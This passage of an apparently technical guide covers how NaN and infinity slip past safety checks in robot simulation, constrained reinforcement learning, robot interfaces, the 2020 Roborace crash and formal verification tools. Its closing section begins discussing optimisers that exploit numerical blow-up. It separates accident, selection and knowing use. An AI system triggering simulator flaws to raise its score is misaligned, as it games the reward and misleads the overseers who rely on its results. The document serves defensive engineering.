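new target = old target + scale × action

Once a target is NaN, no action can repair it. The policy in those tasks also observes its previous action. If that action was NaN, the network's first output after the reset will be NaN too, unless the program clears the stored action.

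The reward function can also store values from earlier steps. Safety Gym computes its reward for progress by subtracting the current distance to the goal from the distance stored at the previous step. If the stored distance is NaN, the next reward is also NaN, even if the robot is back in a valid state.

A reset can leave a NaN in place if it computes new values from old ones. MushroomRL's Ant creates its random starting pose by adding noise to the positions already in memory, which works only if earlier code has restored them, because NaN plus noise is NaN. In a batched reset, mixing old and new states with `mask * initial + (1 - mask) * state` also keeps the NaN, whereas `where(mask, initial, state)` removes it.

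An incomplete reset tends to produce very short episodes. The policy receives a leftover NaN, its action breaks the simulation at the first step, the termination check ends the episode, and the next one begins with the same leftover value. In Ray, an environment can raise a special error when its simulator fails, and the training software then resets the environment without logging an error. According to Ray's documentation, this can lead to infinite loops of resets. A limit on consecutive failures breaks the loop. For example, after three episodes that fail within their first few steps, the program could stop and save the state, or rebuild that copy of the environment.

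## Safety constraints and command limits at run time

Missing a fall wastes part of an episode, but missing a safety violation can make a dangerous policy look safe. The same constraint code may also later run on a real machine, which can't be reset after an accident. The example here is a wheeled robot whose only rule is to stay at least 0.5 metres from any person.

### One rule written four ways

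If d is the distance to a person, a programmer could write the rule in any of these ways:

```
violated  = 0.5 > d
respected = d >= 0.5
respected = not (0.5 > d)
respected = min(distances) >= 0.5     # several people
```

All four give the same result for every finite distance. In the last row of the table, d is one of several distances and the others are 2 metres or more.

| Test | d = 0.3 | d = NaN | d = +infinity |
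|---|---|---|---|
| `violated = 0.5 > d` | violation | **no violation** | **no violation** |
| `respected = d >= 0.5` | violation | violation | **no violation** |
| `respected = not (0.5 > d)` | violation | **no violation** | **no violation** |
| `respected = min(distances) >= 0.5` | violation | depends on `min` | **no violation** |

The word `not` made the Ant's fall test fail-closed, but it makes this check fail-open. The comparison `0.5 > d` is false for NaN, and `not` turns that into true, so the constraint counts as respected. A reviewer therefore has to evaluate the whole expression for NaN, not just look for a negation.

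Taking the minimum first adds a further problem, since minimum functions differ in how they treat NaN.

| Distances | Python `min` | `np.min` | `np.nanmin` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, NaN, 3.0 | 2.0 | NaN | 2.0 |
| NaN, 2.0, 0.3 | NaN | NaN | 0.3 |

In the first row, Python's `min` and `np.nanmin` ignore the person whose distance is unknown, and the robot passes the check. In the second row, someone is standing 0.3 metres away, but Python's `min` and `np.min` return NaN. If the program then tests `0.5 > nearest`, one invalid distance makes it miss a violation that it had measured correctly.

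Infinity passes all four tests because it is greater than 0.5. If a robot's position diverges to infinity, its distance from everyone is infinite. The distance can also become infinite while the position is still finite, because computing it squares the coordinates, and the squares can overflow. Ordinary code can introduce infinity too. A loop that looks for the nearest person often starts with `nearest = inf` and replaces it whenever `d < nearest`. If every distance is NaN, `nearest` stays infinite, and the robot appears to be alone.

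The remedy is to test each distance separately, with an upper limit as well as a lower one. No two points in a room 20 metres square are more than 28.3 metres apart, so 30 is a reasonable upper limit there:

```
respected = (len(distances) == n_people
             and all(0.5 <= d <= 30 for d in distances))
```

The length test is needed because `all` returns true for an empty list, so without it a person-tracker that crashed and returned nothing would pass. These checks don't detect a silent reset, so in MuJoCo the program still needs the clock comparison.

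### Range sensors on real robots

A simulator knows where everyone is, so an infinite distance is always an error. On a real robot it may be a normal reading. Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements* sets the ROS convention for distance sensors, which gives each special value its own meaning:

| Reading | Meaning | Passes `min_range <= d <= max_range` | What the 0.5-metre rule should conclude |
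|---|---|---|---|
| −infinity | object too close to measure | no | violation |
| NaN | faulty reading | no | unknown, so treat as a violation |
| +infinity | probably nothing in range | no | respected |

According to the standard, the range test in the third column rejects all three values, while the reversed test, `d < min_range || d > max_range`, accepts NaN as a valid measurement. But a program that discards every rejected reading loses the minus infinity that marks the nearest object, as in the sonar example. The 0.5-metre rule therefore has to handle the special values before any filter removes them. A laser scan contains hundreds of readings, and a few may be faulty, so a developer might program the robot to stop only when several neighbouring readings fail together.

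### Missed violations in constrained training

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety costs apart from the reward. The optimiser looks for the policy with the highest expected reward J_R whose expected cost J_C stays within a budget b. A common method maximises J_R − λJ_C and adjusts the weight λ after each batch of episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − b))

Here η is a small step size. λ rises when the policy exceeds its budget, which increases the penalty for violations, and falls when the policy stays within it.

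Suppose each step within 0.5 metres of a person counts as one violation, the limit is 25 per episode, and the policy gets too close on 10% of its steps. A full episode of 1,000 steps then has 100 violations, and with η = 0.01, each update should raise λ by 0.75. If the simulation diverges at step 200 of every episode and the constraint check is fail-open, the program counts 20 violations before the failure and none after it. Each update then lowers λ by 0.05, and a λ of 2 reaches zero after 40 updates. From then on, the safety penalty has no weight in the policy's objective, and the training log shows the policy within its limit.

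A termination check doesn't fix this, because an episode that stops early has fewer steps in which to violate anything. If the episode ends correctly at step 200, the total is still 20 violations. One simple correction is to compare rates, since 20 violations in 200 valid steps is 10%, against a budget of 2.5%. Another is to count the 800 missing steps as violations, for a total of 820. This is more cautious, but like any large penalty it can keep the policy away from part of the task.

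An evaluation is more informative if it records the constraint at each step as respected, violated or unknown. This policy's true number of violations over a full episode is between 20 and 820, so reporting only the lower figure is misleading.

Some tasks use a smooth cost, such as max(0, 0.5 − d), which grows as the robot gets closer. A NaN distance can then make J_C NaN, and the effect depends on how the update for λ is coded. In Python, `max(0, nan)` returns 0, so one bad episode sets λ to 0 and switches the constraint off in a single update. With the arguments reversed, λ becomes NaN and stays NaN, which ruins the training run but makes the fault visible.

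### When a safety filter receives NaN

A run-time safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Many filters use a barrier function h, a quantity that is zero or positive when the state is safe. For the 0.5-metre rule, h = d − 0.5. The filter allows h to shrink only slowly when it is already small:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If the robot approaches a stationary person at speed u, then dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α = 2 per second and a person 1 metre away, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second. If the policy outputs 1.5, the filter sends 1.0.

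If d is NaN, so are h and the speed limit. The following versions all behave sensibly for finite distances. The table shows what each one sends when the policy outputs 1.5 metres per second and d is NaN.

| Filter code | Command sent when d is NaN |
|---|---|
| `0 if h < 0 else u` | 1.5 |
| Python `min(u, 2*h)` | 1.5 |
| Python `min(2*h, u)` | NaN |
| `np.minimum(u, 2*h)` | NaN |
| `u if u <= 2*h else 0` | 0 |

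In the first two rows, the filter passes on the policy's action unchanged even though the person's position is unknown. With an infinite distance, the filter sends 1.5 in all five rows.

The policy's action, u, can also be NaN. `min(2*h, u)` returns NaN when the distance is NaN, but when u is NaN it returns `2*h`, the fastest approach the rule permits. With the person 1 metre away, that is 1.0.

A robot with several joints and several obstacles needs a solver, which looks for the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies every constraint. A typical solver improves its answer step by step until the remaining error, or residual, is small enough. The way its stopping rule treats NaN matters as much as the constraint:

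```
while residual > tolerance: improve()          # NaN: stops at once
while not (residual <= tolerance): improve()   # NaN: runs to the iteration limit
```

The first loop ends as though it had succeeded, so the solver may report "solved" and return its starting guess. The second never converges, so it uses up the time for the control step, which is one millisecond on a robot that expects 1,000 commands per second. Other solvers check their inputs and return an error. The developer can check which of these happens by passing NaN to the installed solver.

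Even a correct error report is useless if the calling code ignores it, or responds by sending the policy's original action to keep the robot moving. That disables the filter whenever the filter fails. A safer version checks the inputs, the solver's report and the answer:

```
def safe_command(u_policy, d):
    if not (0 <= d <= 30 and abs(u_policy) <= 1.5):
        return fallback()
    u, solved = solve_filter(u_policy, d)
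    ok = solved and abs(u) <= 1.5 and u <= 2*(d - 0.5) + 1e-6
    return u if ok else fallback()
```

Checking the solver's answer takes one multiplication and a few comparisons and doesn't rely on its stopping rule. The fallback has to work without d or the policy's action, since either may be the value that failed.

### The 2020 Roborace crash

A NaN that passed through checks of this kind caused a real car to crash in Roborace, a competition for driverless racing cars. The car, entered by a team from the Schaffhausen Institute of Technology (SIT) in Switzerland, set off from the start line, turned right and hit a concrete barrier. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 381* dates the crash to 29 October 2020, in the first round of Season Beta 1.1.

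The explanation comes from a Reddit post by one of the team's engineers, which AudiMan2011 copied, with its later updates, into the forum thread *RoboRace*. According to the engineer, the fault arose before the race, on an initialisation lap with a human driver at the wheel. A short spike in the controller's inputs got past the filtering, the steering signal became NaN, and the steering locked fully to the right. When the car received permission to drive itself, it accelerated normally with the steering still locked.

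The team did have safety checks. The last column below is a suggestion for each stage, not something the engineer proposed.

| Stage | What the engineer reported | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Controller input | a brief spike got through | a range test on each input |
| Verification layer | it handled only numbers, so NaN passed | a fail-closed range test |
| Emergency braking | it responded to a system that failed or stopped sending | a test of the values as well as their arrival |
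| Message to the steering | NaN became a very large ordinary number | a refusal to encode NaN |
| Operators' screens | NaN appeared among about 1,500 values, and every warning flag was green | a flag driven by the finiteness test |

The detail about the screens comes from a later comment quoted in *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020).

The conversion in the fourth row makes the fault hard to find in simulation, because a simulation that passes the steering command as a floating-point value never performs it. The car sent its commands over a CAN bus, the standard network inside vehicles, which has no definition of NaN. Software commonly packs a measurement into a CAN message as a scaled integer, and the C language leaves the result of converting NaN to an integer undefined. The usual instruction on x86 processors gives the most negative integer,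 while 64-bit ARM processors give 0. The same steering code could therefore produce full lock on one computer and straight ahead on another. The engineer didn't say how the team's conversion worked, but a check placed after it would receive an ordinary number instead of NaN.

The engineer's post is the only first-hand technical account, and the press reports repeat it. The Next Web (2020) described the writer as someone "claiming to be" one of the engineers, and reported that the team principal told broadcasters the cause wasn't immediately clear. The engineer was "not yet sure" what had caused the spike, and didn't explain how it turned into NaN. Engadget's *Roborace engineer explains why a driverless racecar drove into a wall* (2020) quotes the post as saying that the logs showed the controller trying to steer left. This suggests that the controller was producing usable commands again by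 then, and it is unclear why the steering stayed locked. The team made fixes overnight and finished second the next day, but in a different car, because its own had gone back to the factory.

The crash is evidence that NaN can get through a real machine's safety checks by accident. The NaN appeared while a person was driving, the car's planned path was sound, and no optimiser was exploiting the error. The software gained nothing from the crash, so the case is not evidence that a learning system will learn to trigger NaN.

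### How robot interfaces handle NaN

The simplest policy for an interface is to reject non-finite commands. In libfranka, the C++ library that controls Franka's robot arms, the control functions throw an exception if a commanded torque, position, velocity or pose is NaN or infinity (*Class Robot*), and the calling program has to handle it.

ros2_control, the ROS framework for running robot controllers, added a similar check more recently. Its forward command controller passes commands from other programs straight to the hardware. ROS's *Changelog for package forward_command_controller* (2025) records that version 4.29.0, of 23 July 2025, began to reject non-finite values as they arrive. The framework can also switch to a fallback controller, but the release notes of ros2_control give the trigger as a controller that throws an exception or returns an error. A controller that computes NaN and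 reports success does neither.

The limit in a safety check can itself be NaN. If an operator sets the minimum distance to NaN, a check that reports a violation when `limit > d` never reports one, and a check that allows motion only when `d >= limit` never lets the robot move. Until May 2026, ROS 2 accepted NaN and plus infinity as parameter values even if the developer had declared a permitted range. bartalor (2026), in *node_parameters*, found that NaN passed because the range test, `(value < from) || (value > to)`, is false for NaN. Plus infinity passed because the code first checked whether the value was approximately equal to either end of the range, and that calculation treated plus infinity as equal to any finite number. The fix handles non-finite values separately in the equality test and rewrites the range test as `!(value >= from && value <= to)`. Automatic backports of the fix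 to two older releases, Kilted and Jazzy, ran into conflicts, so developers using those releases should test their own installations.

PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones, can't reject every NaN because some valid commands contain NaN. PX4's *TrajectorySetpoint (UORB message)* defines a NaN in a target position, velocity or acceleration as an instruction not to control that quantity. A program that commands only acceleration sends NaN for the velocity. PX4 may therefore treat NaN output from a broken policy network as a valid command.

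PX4's check on an outside controller doesn't detect NaN either. PX4's *Offboard Mode* describes a steady stream of at least two messages per second as proof that the controller is healthy, so a controller that sends NaN 50 times a second meets the requirement. The Roborace car's emergency braking had the same weakness.

Using NaN as an instruction also requires every piece of code on the way to preserve it. jmltt, in *Platform-Specific PX4 Bug*, reported that on one flight computer, ModalAI's VOXL2, PX4 turned an uncontrolled vertical velocity into a command to descend at the maximum permitted speed. The code that limits the velocity was this:

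```
(value < lower) ? lower : ((value > upper) ? upper : value)
```

Both comparisons are false for NaN, so the expression should return NaN. A ModalAI engineer reproduced the fault and, with the help of an AI coding tool, traced it to the compiler, which had replaced the second comparison with a processor instruction that takes the minimum of two numbers. On that chip, the minimum of NaN and 1.0 is 1.0. PX4 treats downward velocity as positive, so the upper limit is the fastest descent. The fault didn't appear when jmltt ran the same firmware in simulation on a laptop. ModalAI added an explicit NaN check and released a corrected build in July 2026.

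An older forum thread, *NANs not passing to mixer on PX4IO on actuator_controls_0*, describes a similar loss of NaN in motor commands. PX4 uses NaN as the signal to disarm a motor, but on one output path NaN arrived as 0, the middle of the range, and infinity arrived as full scale. In another thread, *PX4IO Mixer uses NaNs to send disarm PWM values*, a user couldn't disarm a drone because a NaN thrust had become 1.

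Other interfaces use NaN for a missing value. In ROS's *TrajectoryPoint* it marks an acceleration or force that the sender left out, and ros2_control prints it for a joint limit that nobody has set. One robot may therefore contain several incompatible meanings:

| Where NaN appears | What it means |
|---|---|
| Motion command to a Franka arm | an error |
| ROS distance reading | faulty measurement |
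| ROS trajectory point | value not supplied |
| ros2_control joint limit | no limit set |
| PX4 target position or velocity | do not control this quantity |
| PX4 motor output | disarm the motor |

Code that connects a policy to such an interface should reject every non-finite output from the network, then insert NaN itself in the fields meant to contain it. Any NaN in the final message is then deliberate.

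### Coding rules

Two sets of rules for C programmers cover this problem. One is MISRA C, a standard for safety-critical software that began in the car industry. Its Directive 4.15, categorized as "required", prohibits code from producing infinities and NaNs undetected. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 D4.15* traces the directive to an amendment to the 2012 edition.

Complying with the directive is harder than running a checker. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 D4.15* describes how the company's Polyspace tool tests for it. The tool reports a computed value that the program passes to another function without first calling `isfinite`. It doesn't report a value that the program uses in a comparison. This code would therefore pass, even though it is the fail-open check from the start of this section:

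```
double d = distance_to_person();
if (0.5 > d) stop();
```

The check also runs only if the user turns on an option for non-finite values, which disables several other checks. A report with no errors may therefore mean that the relevant check did not run.

The CERT C standard, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends testing values that enter a program from outside for NaN and infinity (FLP04-C, reproduced in Qt's *CertC-FLP04*). C's standard input function accepts the typed word "nan" as a number. In the recommendation's example, a bank deposit of NaN passes a check for amounts that are too large and turns the balance into NaN. The same could happen to a robot that reads its speed limit from a text file.

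SEI's *Floating Point (FLP)* rates the severity of ignoring this recommendation as low, but that rating is for software in general, so a team building a robot should make its own assessment. Under SEI's matching rule for Java, developers should also document any decision to accept NaN or infinity in normal operation, which is useful for systems like PX4. The same page calls automatic detection infeasible in the general case, so a person still has to review the comparisons.

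### Choosing the fallback

Zero is a common replacement for a rejected command, but its effect depends on the machine and the interface. A wheeled robot stops when commanded to zero speed, while a drone falls at zero thrust. An arm may drop under its own weight at zero torque, though a Franka arm shouldn't, because libfranka's torque commands exclude the torque that counteracts gravity, which the robot adds itself.

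A robot can repeat its last valid command during a brief fault, as long as the developer works out how long this is safe. For example, suppose the wheeled robot is 1 metre from a stationary person and approaching at 1 metre per second. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop. It must also stay 0.5 metres from the person, which leaves 0.25 metres, so it can repeat the old command for at most 0.25 seconds. If the person is walking towards it, the time is shorter.

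PX4 handles larger failures with a sequence of fallbacks, each needing less information than the one before: hold position, return home, land, and finally descend. According to PX4's *Descend Mode (Multicopter)*, descending needs only the drone's attitude (its orientation in space). The drone stays level and loses height but drifts with the wind. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so according to PX4's *Descend Mode (Fixed-Wing)* it circles at a constant bank angle. It keeps its height for a set time in case the position estimate recovers, then descends at 0.5 metres per second.

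The sequence works only if the last fallback can run on the information still available. In the forum thread *Sudden Motor Stop Mid-Air [Autopilot disengaged, switching to terminate]*, a user described a drone whose motors stopped in flight. At the time, Descend mode required a valid altitude estimate, and PX4 moved on to termination if there was none. A developer replied that version 1.16 had removed the requirement.

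Triggering a fallback too easily can also cause problems. In *Failsafe Triggered*, a user of PX4 1.15 reported drones that switched to a "blind land" about 250 seconds into each flight. The GPS was still delivering data, but the software discarded every sample that failed a quality check and declared the velocity invalid when a time limit passed without an accepted sample. Raising that limit from 5 to 10 seconds made the landings less frequent, but the drones began to circle when they should have hovered. The user's solution was to keep using the doubtful samples once GPS was in use, though the user wasn't sure this was safe. Rejecting doubtful measurements involves a trade-off because they can still contain information, but a program can reject a NaN immediately because it contains none.

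The program also needs a rule for returning to normal control. One valid command isn't enough, because a NaN left in a controller's memory or an actuator stuck at its limit can outlast the fault that caused it. The SIT car's steering locked during the initialisation lap, well before the start. A start-line check that the steering command was finite and the wheels were at the commanded angle would probably have prevented the car from starting.

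## Formal proofs about models that can produce NaN

A formal proof can cover every run of a model, whereas a run-time check tests one state at a time. The developer states a property, such as "the robot's speed never exceeds 10 metres per second", and a proof tool derives it from the model's equations or the program's code. A correct proof can still be useless for a run that contains NaN. The model may not include NaN, in which case the proof doesn't apply to the run, or the property may be worded so that NaN satisfies it.

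### Proofs over the real numbers

KeYmaera X is a prover for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with a controller's discrete decisions. It works with real numbers, which include neither infinity nor NaN. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes the logic of its predecessor, KeYmaera, as real-valued too.

The unstable spring from earlier, which starts at x = 1 metre and v = 125 metres per second, shows what such a proof covers. For an ideal spring of the same stiffness, v² + 62,500x² never changes, because its rate of change is

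2v × (−62,500x) + 2 × 62,500x × v = 0

The quantity starts at 78,125, so the speed can never exceed √78,125, or about 280 metres per second. The theorem is correct, but in a simulation with a step of 0.01 seconds, the speed reaches 500 metres per second at the first update.

Part of this mismatch comes from the time step, and a developer can remove that part by proving theorems about the update rule instead of the continuous motion. The number format still causes a mismatch. The 32-bit program stops matching the real-arithmetic update rule at update 58, when the force overflows, and first produces NaN at update 59. In real arithmetic, the position at update 59 is −4⁵⁹ metres, about −3.3 × 10³⁵, which is absurd but still a real number. "The position is finite at every step" is therefore a true theorem about the update rule, but the program does not satisfy it.

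*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes two tools that connect KeYmaera X proofs to running code. ModelPlex derives monitors, which are conditions that check at run time whether the real system still behaves like the model. These conditions also use real arithmetic, which a processor can't execute exactly. VeriPhy therefore turns the verified model into machine code for a sandbox around the controller, and a chain of proofs extends the safety result to that code.

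A developer who translates a monitor by hand has to be more careful, because a prover that works with real numbers can rewrite `v <= 10` as `not (v > 10)` when it simplifies a formula, and that version fails open because it is true when `v` is NaN.

### Proofs over floating-point numbers

Other tools analyze floating-point values directly. Many rely on an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. To prove a property, the developer gives the solver a formula that describes a violation. If the solver returns "unsat", no violation exists.

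Most solvers accept a common language, SMT-LIB. Its rules for floating-point numbers, which Tinelli and Brain (2014), in *FloatingPoint*, based largely on the 2008 edition of IEEE 754, treat NaN as follows:

- The comparisons `fp.lt`, `fp.leq`, `fp.gt`, `fp.geq` and `fp.eq` are false if either side is NaN.
- `fp.isNaN` and `fp.isInfinite` test for the special values.
- Each format has exactly one NaN, so the logical equality `=` is true when both sides are NaN. A developer who translates the NaN test `x == x` with `=` instead of `fp.eq` gets a test that always passes.
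- `fp.to_real`, which converts to a real number, has no specified result for NaN or infinity.

For example, suppose a robot on a rail should move at 5 metres per second towards a target at position w relative to the robot. The program computes the robot's velocity as 5 × w/|w|, and the speed limit is 10 metres per second.

```
(declare-const w Float32)
(define-fun five  () Float32 ((_ to_fp 8 24) RNE 5.0))
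(define-fun limit () Float32 ((_ to_fp 8 24) RNE 10.0))
(define-fun speed () Float32
  (fp.abs (fp.mul RNE five (fp.div RNE w (fp.abs w)))))

(push 1)
(assert (fp.gt speed limit))          ; is any speed above the limit?
(check-sat)                           ; unsat: no
(pop 1)

(assert (not (fp.leq speed limit)))   ; does any speed fail "at most 10"?
(check-sat)                           ; sat: yes, for example when w = 0
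```

The first query proves that no 32-bit value of w gives a speed above the limit. The second finds w = 0, where the robot has reached its target and the program computes 0/0. If the robot stays there for a whole run, its computed speed is NaN at every step. The statement "no step has a speed above 10" is then true, while "every step has a speed of at most 10" is false.

If a developer converts the speed to a real number first, the result for NaN is unspecified, so the solver can assign it any value. Neither wording of the property is provable, because the solver can assign a value above 10. But if the developer uses the solver to find a design that works, it can assign a value below 10 and return a design whose speed is NaN.

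Verification tools can contain the same error. The Haskell verification library SBV defines its own greater-than comparison because Haskell's default, `not (x <= y)`, is wrong for NaN, according to a comment in its source code on Hackage, Haskell's package site.

### Temporal-logic monitors

Signal temporal logic is a language for requirements on values that change over time, such as "the speed is always at most 10". A monitor tests a recorded or live signal against the requirement and can also compute a robustness score, which measures how far the signal is from breaking it. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which describes a library for building such monitors, gives an example with a limit of 1.1. One signal satisfies the limit and scores +0.048, its margin where it comes closest to the limit, while another violates the limit and scores −0.198.

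Under the rules in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the score for "v is at most 10" at one step is 10 − v, and "always" takes the lowest score over time. In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), a positive result means the specification is satisfied, a negative one means it is violated, and zero is inconclusive. That paper defines a signal as a list of real numbers between −C and C, so a signal cannot contain NaN.

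A program that computes the lowest score can still receive a NaN. In the table, m is the score at each step and `worst` starts at infinity. Run A has speeds of 4, 7, NaN and NaN, as can happen when a simulation diverges. Run B has speeds of 4, 12, NaN and 7, and breaks the limit at the second step.

| Update at each step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Python `worst = min(worst, m)` | 3 | −2 |
| Python `worst = min(m, worst)` | NaN | 3 |
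| `worst = np.minimum(worst, m)` | NaN | NaN |
| `worst = np.fmin(worst, m)` | 3 | −2 |

The first and last versions skip NaN, so Run A passes with a margin of 3 although half of it is invalid. The second version loses the violation in Run B because NaN replaces the −2 and the next score then replaces the NaN. With `np.minimum` the NaN persists, so the run shows no violation if the final test is `worst < 0` but fails the requirement if the test is `worst > 0`.

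A monitor that skips NaN values may have no values left to compare, for example if a requirement covers only the last tenth of a second. *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (2014) defines the minimum of an empty set as plus infinity, which would be the best possible score.

The yes-or-no version of the logic has a similar problem, even if the developer words the requirement correctly. Yamaguchi and colleagues build every formula from "greater than c" tests. "At most 10" becomes "not greater than 10", and "always" becomes "not at some time not". After the double negatives cancel, "the speed is always at most 10" means "at no time is the speed greater than 10", which NaN satisfies if a program evaluates it literally. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* defines "at most" directly, and NaN fails that test. The two definitions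 agree for every real-valued signal, so a developer has to test the installed monitor with NaN.

Rejecting infinite scores afterwards is not a reliable fix. RTAMT has a variant of the logic that separates a system's inputs from its outputs, and there an infinite score is a normal result. It can mean, for instance, that the system satisfied "answer every request" because no request came. It is safer to test each sample before computing its score:

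```
m = 10 - v if 0 <= v <= 1000 else -inf
```

Minus infinity is lower than any other score, so all four versions in the table then return minus infinity for both runs.

### Proving that NaN cannot arise

A stronger remedy is to prove first that no operation overflows or produces NaN for any input within stated bounds, and then prove the safety property. With overflow and NaN ruled out, comparisons behave as they do for real numbers, so either wording of the speed limit works. For the robot on the rail, the first proof fails until the developer handles w = 0 separately and excludes infinite positions.

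According to AdaCore's *Semantics of Floating Point Operations*, SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with its own proof tool, treats infinity and NaN as invalid and generates proof obligations to show that they cannot occur. The proofs assume true 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic and rounding to nearest. On x86 processors, some intermediate results can have extra precision, so the developer may need compiler options to prevent this.

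Dross and Kanig, in *Making Proofs of Floating-Point Programs Accessible to Regular Developers*, show how much the code has to contain. Their example computes the weighted average of 100 numbers. At first, SPARK reported a possible overflow at every arithmetic operation. To remove these reports, they made four changes:

- They limited each number to between −167,772 and 167,772.
- They required each weight to be either zero or between 2⁻⁶³ and 1, because dividing by a smaller number could overflow.
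- They stated a range for the result of each function.
- They added lemmas, small facts with their own proofs, such as that adding the same number to two others preserves their order.

The resulting proof rules out overflow but permits an average of up to about 1.5 × 10²⁶, although the true average can never exceed 167,772. Similarly, a proof that a speed is finite can be much too weak to show that the speed is safe. Dross and Kanig then bound the rounding error, which allows a tighter range.

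SPARK's proof covers only calls that respect the stated ranges. If unproved code, such as the interface to a policy network, passes in a value that causes an overflow, the program may continue. According to GCC's *Pragma Check_Float_Overflow*, the GNAT Ada compiler normally generates infinities and NaN instead of raising an exception. A compiler switch makes the program test SPARK's contracts at run time, but whether the tests catch NaN depends on how the contracts are written. NaN satisfies the example's requirement that the sum of the weights is not zero, but it fails the range the example gives for the same sum.

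**Frama-C**, a set of analysis tools for C, relies more on the user to check its alarms. One of its tools, Eva (called Value in 2016), computes the range of each variable. In the mailing-list thread *division by zero and wp plugin + float model*, a user let x vary between −1 and 1 and computed 1/x. Frama-C warned that the result might not be finite, then marked the assertion that it was finite as "valid". Yakobowski (2016) replied that the tool assumes the value is finite after raising the alarm. A later "valid" therefore holds only if someone has ruled out every earlier alarm.

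The same applies to a safety assertion. If an earlier alarm about NaN is still open, `speed <= 10` can be marked "valid" later in the code even though the speed may be NaN. Polyspace, the commercial tool from the previous section, works similarly. MathWorks' *Order of Code Prover Run-Time Checks* shows it flagging a possible NaN and then excluding that path from the next checks. An auditor should therefore count the open alarms as well as the safety assertions that passed.

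Contradictory assumptions are a more serious problem, because a prover can derive anything from them. *Oddities in the modeling of floats and doubles* (Ian, 2016) reported that another Frama-C tool, WP, had this fault. After a call to a function whose specification guaranteed NaN, WP proved the statement "false", so it could have proved any safety property. A developer can test for this by having the installed tool try to prove "false" at the end of a function. If the proof succeeds and the program can reach that point, the assumptions are contradictory.

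Proving that a whole physics engine never overflows would be much harder than proving it for a weighted average, because a contact solver divides by quantities it computes during the run. It is more manageable to treat the engine's output as arbitrary, possibly NaN, and prove that a fail-closed test stops every invalid value before it reaches the reward and constraint code. This proof requires an analysis that allows non-finite values. According to MathWorks' *Consider non finite floats*, Polyspace assumes by default that unknown values are finite, and its Bug Finder tool marks comparisons that use `isinf` as dead code, so a developer who deletes dead code could remove the test.

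### Neural-network verifiers

A neural-network verifier tries to prove a property of the network's output for every input in a region, usually by computing bounds on that output. NaN could in principle produce a false "safe". If an upper bound became NaN, code that rejects the network only when `upper > limit` would accept it. There appears to be no documented case in which a neural-network or reachability verifier returned "safe" because a bound was NaN. (Reachability verifiers bound the states that a system can reach.)

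The documented false results have other causes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes the closest one. The certifier it examines bounds how strongly a network's output responds to changes in its input. For a network with tiny weights, floating-point imprecision made that bound 0 instead of about 7 × 10⁻¹². A bound of 0 implies that changing the input never changes the output, so the certifier approved a network that was not robust.

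In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks with deliberately hidden violations and found that three established verifiers sometimes certified them. Two of the verifiers shared code that contained a wrong assumption about one type of layer. The third may have had a problem with how it used an outside solver.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) links NaN to false alarms. CBMC, which analyses C programs, returned 121 incorrect "unsafe" results on neural-network code, and the inputs in its supposed counterexamples tended to include zeros and NaN.

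Rounding alone can invalidate a proof over real numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) added a million to the output of each neuron in an image classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic the changes almost cancel, so a formally verified certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers caused rounding errors, and for 24 of the approved images Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. This weakness came from Murray's changes rather than from training, and the same search found no such failures in the original network.

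Murray's own certifier follows the two-stage approach. For each layer, it first checks that no sum can overflow. Apart from a tiny allowance for underflow, the main condition is

A × R × (1 + γ) + B < largest finite value

Here A is the length of the longest row of weights, R bounds the length of the layer's input vector, γ allows for rounding and B is the largest bias. With A = 50 and R = 100, the products sum to at most about 5,000, far below the 32-bit limit of 3.4 × 10³⁸. The certifier then bounds the layer's rounding error and includes it in R for the next layer. The final theorem is that for every representable input in the region, the network runs without overflow and chooses the same class.

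The theorem requires the weights to be finite and the activation functions to add no rounding error, which excludes sigmoid and tanh. It also covers only inputs within the region, so a program that relies on it has to reject NaN before calling the network.

### A template property

The following property can be adapted to most simulations:

```
for every step from 0 to T, with no step missing:
  finite:    no value in the state is NaN or infinite
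  in range:  low <= x <= high, for every value x in the state
  safe:      speed <= 10
```

The developer has to state the property over floating-point values, because over real numbers the "finite" line is always true. The range test already covers non-finite values, but the separate line keeps the requirement explicit in case a tool rewrites the comparisons. It also shows whether a proof failed because of a non-finite value.

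The limits of the range test should come from the machine and its surroundings, so that the test also excludes states that are finite but impossible. Limits chosen only to prevent overflow can be as loose as the one in the weighted-average example.

Without the words "with no step missing", an empty run would satisfy the property, as it satisfies any statement about every step, and so would a run that crashed halfway if the first half was safe. For MuJoCo, the property must also require the clock to advance by one time step at each update, to exclude silent resets.

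## Evidence that optimisers exploit numerical blow-up

Guards and proofs against non-finite values matter more if optimisation leads towards the states they exclude. Stories of agents that "exploited a simulator bug" are common, but are often told without distinguishing three claims.

| Claim | What it means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | the agent's actions trigger a numerical failure that brings it no benefit | failures become no more common as the search goes on |
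| Selection | the failure raises the score, so the search keeps the behaviour that causes it | failures become more common during the search, and rarer once they score badly |
| Knowing use | the system represents the flaw and triggers it on purpose | the system describes the flaw, or changes its behaviour when told that the flaw is gone |

Selection requires no understanding. A search that ranks candidates by score will copy whatever scores well.

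The Roborace crash, the can that PhysX threw out of the basket and the NaN cylinder in Isaac Gym were all accidents, because none benefited the policy or controller.

### An aircraft brake with zero force

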